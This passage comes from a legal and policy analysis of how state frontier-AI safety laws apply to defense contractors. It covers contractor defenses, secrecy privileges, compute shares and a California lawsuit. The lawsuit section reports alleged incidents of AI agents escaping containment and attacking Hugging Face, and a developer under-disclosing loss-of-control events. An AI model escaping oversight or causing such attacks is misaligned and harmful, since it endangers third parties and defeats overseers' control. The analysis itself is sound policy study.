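The lower courts dismissed the suit, reasoning that state injury law does not apply to contractors in combat operations under military command. The Justice Department also argued for preemption, even though the Army had blamed Fluor. The Supreme Court ruled for Hencely, 6–3, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did. Thomas, again writing for the majority, also rejected the argument that the Constitution's war powers bar such suits even without a statute. Those powers are therefore unlikely to block a California penalty for failing to file a report, since they did not block a suit over a bombing on a base in a war zone.

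*Hencely* also bears on the older dispute about neutral state laws that burden federal work. The majority wrote that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states may regulate contractors "on the same terms as any private company," even if doing so indirectly burdens federal activities. That is close to Justice Stevens's position in *North Dakota*. Because *Hencely* was an injury case, a lower court could treat this remark as not binding for regulatory laws, but the remark makes the Third Circuit's broader view of immunity in *CoreCivic* harder to defend.

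### Do these defenses cover silence?

None of these rulings involved a fine for failing to report. The closest Supreme Court case is probably *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016). A Navy recruiting contractor had texted people without their consent, and a federal statute set damages for each message. The Court refused to protect the contractor because it had allegedly violated the Navy's instructions, but did not suggest that *Yearsley* was limited to physical harm.

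California could argue that judges created these defenses for injury claims, and that a penalty enforces a regulatory statute, which *Hencely* allows states to apply to contractors. The developer could reply that the test under *Boyle* is whether state law conflicts with a federal decision, regardless of whether the money goes to a victim or to the state. The developer seems right about the test, but it would still have to identify a federal decision about disclosure. The Army's approval of the model's design would not help, because a company can build exactly what the Army ordered and still report an accident.

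The defense therefore depends on what the Army told the company about reporting:

| What happened between the company and the Army | Strength of a contractor defense |
|---|---|
| The Army ordered the company not to tell any state | Strong, if the official had authority to give the order |
| The company asked to release the facts, as its contract required, and the Army refused | Strong for the facts that the Army withheld |
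| The company asked, but the Army had not answered by the deadline | Uncertain |
| The contract required approval, but the company never asked | Weak |
| The contract did not restrict disclosure | None |
| The company hid what it knew from the Army too | None |

A contractor defense matters most in New York, because California's contract-conflict clause often makes the defense unnecessary there. Under *Boyle*, a duty in a federal contract can displace a directly contrary state duty if a uniquely federal interest is at stake, even if no statute or regulation requires the contract term. The defense would help a company whose prototype agreement bans outside reports but lacks the Pentagon's standard clause.

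New York would still have a good counterargument in most cases. The Second Circuit held in *Badilla v. Midwest Air Traffic Control* (2021) that a significant conflict exists only if the challenged act can reasonably be considered the military's own decision. A company that stayed silent only because it assumed the Army would want silence would not meet that test, since it made the decision itself.

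### The state secrets privilege

If the accident had happened on a classified network, the federal government might invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court. The modern privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of an Air Force bomber, and their widows sought the accident report. The Air Force said the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report, even from the trial judge. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

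Only the federal government can claim the state secrets privilege, so a developer cannot use it to withhold information that is merely embarrassing to the company. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If California sued a developer, the federal government would not be a party and would have to step in to claim the privilege.

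If a court accepts a claim of state secrets privilege, it excludes the secret evidence. It must then dismiss the lawsuit if the state cannot prove its case without that evidence, if the company needs the evidence for a valid defense, or if continuing would risk exposing the secret. Otherwise, the lawsuit continues. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit voted 6–5 to dismiss a suit against a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly arranged flights for the CIA's secret transfers of detainees.

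The privilege would have little effect in the crane case, since many people at the port saw the accident. If the only witnesses had been cleared staff on a secret program, the privilege would probably end the case. In cases between these extremes, a penalty suit should be easier to try than an injury suit. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, feared that contractors would demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about their decisions. The main questions in a penalty suit are what the company knew, when it knew it and whom it told.

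Congress can also stop state inquiries. In 2006, officials in several states asked phone companies whether they had given customer records to the National Security Agency, and the federal government sued to stop the inquiries. In 2007, a federal judge in San Francisco declined to block them. The next year, Congress barred states from investigating communications providers' alleged help to intelligence agencies, penalizing providers for it, or requiring providers to disclose it.

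That statute, 50 U.S.C. 1885b, defines providers broadly enough to include companies that offer remote computing to the public. A developer that hosts its models online could argue that the statute covers an intelligence agency's use of them. Congress wrote it for surveillance, so a court might read it more narrowly. It would not help with an Army logistics project.

### California's suit against OpenAI

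California Attorney General Rob Bonta has already sued a frontier developer, OpenAI, though not over defense work. He filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. It alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI reportedly learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

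The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and make each of the two defendants pay $2,500 per violation.

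The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which follows from the act's definitions. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The closest reporting category is a model deceiving its developer, but that counts only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the event anyway and has since asked California to toughen the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

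SB 53 could still play a part. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If OpenAI's published framework also included those policies, the alleged failure would resemble a breach of SB 53's duty to follow the framework, which applies even when there is no incident to report.

California's investigation of OpenAI shows how hard it can be to get facts even without military secrecy. The Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to the company at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

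OpenAI denies that it has been evasive. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesperson called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent." He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

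Neither that statement nor the complaint's introduction mentions OpenAI's federal contracts. A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to move a case to federal court, so OpenAI's deadline had not passed by early December. But the federal officer removal statute does not seem to cover a company's tests of its own models.

### If the agents had escaped during defense work

If OpenAI had been testing a cyber model for the Pentagon, it would have a good argument for removing the case to federal court, and the Pentagon might tell it to withhold documents that California wanted. California knows about the 80 incidents because OpenAI told it, but on a classified program even the number of incidents could be secret.

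OpenAI's defense to the nuisance claim would depend on who designed the tests. The complaint alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments. If the Pentagon approved a precise plan for testing the model that way, and OpenAI followed the plan and warned of the danger, OpenAI could rely on *Boyle*. If the Pentagon asked only for a capable model and left the testing to OpenAI, the case would be much closer to *Hencely*.

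California would also have trouble getting the same court order. While an order changing how OpenAI tests its commercial models would regulate a private business, one changing how it tests a model for the Pentagon could override the Pentagon's decisions about the work. The Ninth Circuit struck down California's cleanup law in *Boeing* for a similar reason.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public would change least, because the Pentagon would not have told the company what to promise its other customers. Rubenstein similarly argues that state consumer law still covers detention companies that advertise compliance with federal standards they do not meet. A state investigating a defense supplier may therefore do better to sue over the company's statements than over its omissions. The company could protect itself by stating that its public count of incidents excludes any it is not allowed to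 disclose.

### Is the fine large enough to matter?

California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.5 percent of a $200 million contract, the ceiling for the Pentagon's 2025 prototype deals. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is 1.5 percent.

Suppose the developer in the crane case expects to earn a 20 percent profit on such a contract, or $40 million, and fears that the Army will cancel the contract if it reports the accident. Even if the state were certain to discover the violation and impose the full $1 million penalty, silence would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of cancellation was above 2.5 percent. If the state had a 50 percent chance of finding out, that threshold would fall to 1.25 percent.

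If a company failed to report 80 incidents that all met SB 53's reporting threshold, and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $80 million. But most losses of control do not injure anyone, and the act does not require companies to report those.

Penalties for misleading the public can be far larger than penalties for staying silent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted many thousands of misleading communications. A developer that publicly promises to report every serious incident and then hides one to please a customer could face a similar claim.

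A company that hides an accident from both the state and the Army may also breach its contract and lose future work. Enforcement is harder when the Army knows about the accident but would rather the state did not. The fine then gives the company little reason to report, because reporting could put its contract at risk. The Army can change this more easily than either state can. If it approved the release of basic facts about accidents in advance, reporting would no longer endanger the contract, and even a $1 million fine would be reason enough to report.

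## How much frontier development could go uncovered?

Very little known frontier development is uncovered, if "uncovered" means that no one has a duty under either state's act for a model. Neither act covers models that agencies train themselves, but companies have trained every model publicly known to exceed 10^26 operations. The table below applies the legal tests to the four kinds of defense work. The first three columns assume that a large frontier developer sells directly to the agency. "Unless blocked" means that a contract term, secrecy law or a federal order may displace some or all of the duty.

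| State duty | Commercial sale | Modified version | Contract-only model | Government-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Applies | Applies | Applies unless blocked | Does not apply |
| Follow the framework | Applies, unless blocked for the agency's use | Applies unless blocked | Applies unless blocked | Does not apply |
| Publish a transparency report | Applies at the public launch | Applies unless blocked, if the changes are substantial | Applies unless blocked, once the agency has the model for more than testing | Does not apply |
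| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Applies | Applies unless blocked | Applies unless blocked | Does not apply |
| Report critical safety incidents | Applies, unless blocked for incidents at the agency | Applies unless blocked | Applies unless blocked | Does not apply |
| Warn an authority of imminent danger within 24 hours | Applies | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
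| File a statement and pay a fee (New York only) | Applies | Applies | Applies, unless perhaps the developer's only New York work is federal | Does not apply |
| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | Applies | Applies, except for classified details | Applies, except for classified details | Does not apply |

The entries in the last column are close to certain for an agency and probable for a private firm that runs a national laboratory. The New York entries also assume that someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in that state.

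### Why a sale to the Pentagon leaves the training covered

When Google sells the Pentagon the same Gemini model it sells to everyone else, there is only one training run, and the sale doesn't change Google's duties for it. The states may lose some information about what happens on the Pentagon's networks, but not about how Google trained the model.

Most of the work that goes into a modified version is covered for the same reason. *The Decoder*, one of two outlets that describe a Pentagon plan for such versions, reports that companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train copies of their models on classified data in secure data centers, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. If that extra training used 1 percent as much computing as the original model, about 99 percent of the total computing would still have gone into a model that the company must account for publicly.

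A model supplied only under government contract has no public counterpart, so if secrecy law blocks the reports on it, only the company's general framework is left. If the government trains the model itself, there is no framework either.

### Known models above the threshold

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, listed 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. It estimated that two exceeded 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI later put xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. No US agency or national laboratory trained Grok 4 or any model on the 2025 list.

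So the government accounts for none of the three known models. The real total is surely higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Companies often keep their training figures private, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Even the count of three is uncertain, because Claude Opus 4 may not have crossed the threshold. Epoch's estimate for it ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

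The count would also miss almost all defense work. Epoch searched company releases, public leaderboards and popular downloads, where a secret model wouldn't appear. It also doesn't separately count versions built on the same model, so it would leave out a version adapted for the Army even if the Army announced it. One secret model could change the result a good deal. If an agency had secretly trained one model above the threshold, and Epoch's projection of 10 public ones was right, the government's share would be one in eleven, or 9 percent.

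### Who has the computing power

Computing capacity is harder to hide than a model, and most of it is private. The private sector's share of world AI capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Using a separate dataset on chip purchases, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

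The other 20 percent in the public-private comparison does not measure how much computing capacity is beyond the reach of state law, because the figure is global and includes other governments' machines and mixed public-private projects. The underlying data also cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites Epoch's documentation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the comparison, also cautions that a machine's theoretical speed does not necessarily show how useful it is for large training runs.

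A better comparison sets federal machines against the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five of them used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 chip:

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
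| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* relies heavily on figures for spending and electrical power.

The Energy Department's largest machines have far less computing power. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for AI work. Lux, the newest, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Together with two older machines, Aurora and Frontier, they are equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100s, or 2 percent of what the five laboratories used.

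However, frontier development means research and training, and the laboratories also use their chips to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between development and serving customers in 2025. If the other four did the same, the five had about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for development. Even if the four federal machines did nothing but train frontier models, they would then make up just under 4 percent of the combined total. In practice, they are used much of the time for scientific simulation, and El Capitan is used mainly for nuclear weapons work.

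This measure also has a gap, because an agency can train a model on rented chips, which would count as private capacity even if the project were classified. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts world capacity at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so most of it lies outside the five laboratories.

### How fast a federal machine could cross the threshold

The federal share is small, but 10^26 operations is no longer a great deal of computing. The time a machine needs is:

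days = 10^26 / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)

If 100,000 chips can each do 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and a training run achieves 40 percent of that theoretical speed (its utilization), together they would do 10^20 useful operations per second. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.64 × 10^24 operations, so the run would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

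Those numbers roughly describe Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* says it will be the largest AI supercomputer at any of the department's laboratories. The next table applies the formula to other machines, assuming 40 percent utilization and a whole machine working on one model. For El Capitan, it instead uses the 16.7 exaflops (16.7 × 10^18 operations per second) that the machine reached on an AI benchmark, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

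| Machine | Status | AI chips | Days to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (Livermore, California) | Running | About 44,000 | 69 |
| Lux (Oak Ridge, Tennessee) | Running | 4,000 | 289 |
| Equinox (Argonne, Illinois) | Planned | 10,000 | 116 |
| Solstice (Argonne, Illinois) | Planned | 100,000 | 12 |
| Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, for comparison | Private | Equivalent to 700,000 H100s | 4 |

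El Capitan could therefore train a frontier model in about ten weeks if Livermore used it for nothing else. It was the largest known public AI supercomputer as of May 2025, but it had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*.

Lux looks less capable when its schedule is considered. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for AI in science, and sells the rest. Each node has eight chips. If the mission used its entire half for a year to train one model, it would do about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. Training at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision could double the speed and just about reach the threshold. When the department announced Lux, the laboratory's director said it would have three times El Capitan's AI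 performance, but the published specifications don't seem to support that for training.

The planned machines are less certain. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both Solstice and Equinox as "in the planning stages," although the department had expected Equinox in 2026. Lockwood, who follows supercomputing, finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice. The funding could matter legally, because a company that trained its own commercial model there would still be the developer. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, has also announced two machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos in New Mexico. They will use Vera Rubin, the NVIDIA generation after Blackwell.

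The record for private data center capacity is rising faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months. If that continues and a federal machine takes 21 months to build, the record will be eight times higher when the machine opens than when construction began.

### What federal contracts are worth

Spending is the only one of the three measures that could pick up contract-only models trained on a company's own chips. BP3's *Federal AI Adoption in 2026*, which relays research by Brookings and the IBM Center for The Business of Government, reports that agencies had obligated (legally committed) $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024. The contracts' potential value, which is what agencies could spend if they used every option, was $91.8 billion. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* attributes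 98.9 percent of the potential value to the Defense Department.

The obligated sum better reflects current work. It equals 2.5 percent of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, which Quartz puts at $285.9 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, and its 2025 Pentagon deal, at its $200 million ceiling, would pay for 0.4 percent of that.

Most of the $7.2 billion probably has nothing to do with training frontier models, since an "AI contract" can be for software, consulting or data analysis. But public contract data also leave out classified purchases, and nobody outside the government can say how large those are.

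### Three readings of the carve-outs

The uncovered share depends far more on how one reads the carve-outs than on how one measures it. If only government-trained models fall outside the laws, the share is zero by the count of known models and at most 4 percent by computing capacity. The figure is probably below 1 percent, because federal computers are mostly used for other work.

Contract-only models could add to the uncovered share. OpenAI used about 28 percent of the five laboratories' computing power, so if the others pay similar prices, its $50 billion implies about $175 billion for all five in 2026. Half of that, or roughly $88 billion, would be for development. If agencies spent all $7.2 billion of their obligated AI money on contract-only training, that would equal about 8 percent of development spending, or 12 percent with the federal machines included. A more realistic ceiling is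 the $800 million total for the four prototype deals of 2025. Even if the companies had spent all of it on contract-only training in a single year, it would equal about 1 percent.

Finally, suppose that a federal contract exempted *every* model its holder trains from the state laws. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which own three of the five laboratories, have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). Together they account for 64 percent of the five laboratories' computing power. Anthropic would bring the share to 84 percent if it still held any federal contract, and adding Meta would bring it to 100 percent.

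| What escapes | Known models above 10^26 | Highest plausible share of development | Likely share | Support in the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-trained models only | 0 of 3 | 4% | Below 1% | Strong |
| Contract-only models as well | 0 of 3 | 12% | 1–2% | Partial |
| Every model of any federal contractor | 2 or 3 of 3 | 100% | 64–100% | None |

The percentages are rough. They combine capacity from late 2025 with spending from 2026, and they exclude secret programs.

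The statutes and the Constitution support exempting government-trained models. They only partly support exempting contract-only models, because a contract term or secrecy rule displaces individual duties and normally leaves the framework in place. The 1–2 percent is therefore better understood as work the states might learn little about than as work outside the law.

Nothing in either act supports exempting all of a contractor's models, since even California's contract-conflict clause displaces only individual duties. Such an exemption would also be absurdly easy to get if any federal contract were enough. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* counts 28 agencies with AI contracts, including the National Transportation Safety Board, whose only one is worth less than $300,000. A contract that small could exempt all of a developer's models from both laws.

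### What would enlarge the gap

**A government-led frontier project** would do the most to raise the share, and the Pentagon has asked for enough money to start one. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal." New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that price, $46 billion would buy the equivalent of about 920,000 H100s, which would have placed the Pentagon between SpaceXAI and Meta in computing power at the end of 2025.

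There are good reasons to doubt that the Pentagon's request for AI chips would produce a government-trained frontier model. Congress may not fund it, and the Pentagon could use the chips to run companies' models instead of training its own. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* identifies only one procurement line, for $4.2 billion. That is enough for about 84,000 H100-equivalents, and it depends entirely on a special budget bill. Larger headline figures are mostly for other things. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* requests $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy," but more than half appears to be for the drone program described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

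The Genesis Mission is the closest existing example of a government-led project. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, which is a different goal from building the most capable general model. The government would also need more than chips. Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than its smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, suggests that money is easier to get than good algorithms. Most of the people who know how to build frontier models work for the companies.

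**Exclusive training contracts.** One of the $200 million prototype deals from 2025 might pay for a model that counts as a frontier model under both acts, though not one that rivals the best commercial models. At the speeds in the threshold calculation, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, so the final training run would cost about $111 million if chips rent for $4 an hour. Experiments and staff would add a lot to that. A start-up with no other income would also stay below the revenue threshold, so it would not have to produce a framework.

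The evidence suggests that the Pentagon prefers to adapt models it can buy. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also describes the classified training plan as using copies of companies' models. This makes sense because training a model from scratch would mean paying again for abilities that the commercial model already has. Exclusive contracts would become more attractive if the companies refused to modify their public models, or if an agency wanted to control all the training data.

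**Contract terms that forbid state reporting** are the option an agency could use soonest, because they require neither chips nor an appropriation. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" shows that it can put a standard term into its AI contracts. No published contract is known to forbid state reporting, but heavy redactions make this weak evidence that no such terms exist.

The effect of such a term would depend on its wording. A ban on reporting about *work under the contract* would block only reports of incidents at the agency. A ban on reporting about *the model* could block many more if the model was also sold to the public, because the company might argue that it could not tell California about an accident at a hospital. A court would probably reject that argument. If the company won, a few such contracts could stop incident reports to California on the main models of laboratories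 with 64 percent of the computing power. New York's duty to report and both states' duty to publish a framework would mostly survive.

### Share of development and share of risk

A small uncovered share of development could account for a larger share of the risk. Suppose that 1 percent of frontier development is uncovered, and that each unit of it is ten times as likely to contribute to a catastrophe as a unit of covered work. The uncovered part would account for about 9 percent of the total risk. It would have to be 99 times as dangerous per unit to account for half.

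Some defense models might be more dangerous than average because an agency may want a model that refuses less, knows more about weapons or can attack computer networks. A model trained on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could also reveal secrets if a foreign government stole its weights. But a model on an isolated network with a few thousand cleared users gives criminals far fewer chances to misuse it than a public chatbot with a billion users, and the military has its own security staff. Nobody has published data that would settle whether the ratio is nearer to ten or to one-tenth.

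Computing power is a poor guide to danger. A specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations could worry a weapons expert more than a general model a thousand times larger, but neither act would cover the biology model, even if a company sold it openly.

State coverage also would not remove most of the extra risk, since neither act bars a dangerous model. When a defense model falls outside their laws, the states lose the chance to learn from an accident on a military network before the same flaw causes one in a civilian hospital. That loss is greatest for modified versions, which share most of their training with models that the public uses. These versions add almost nothing to the uncovered share of development, but a blocked incident report about one of them could matter to millions of people.
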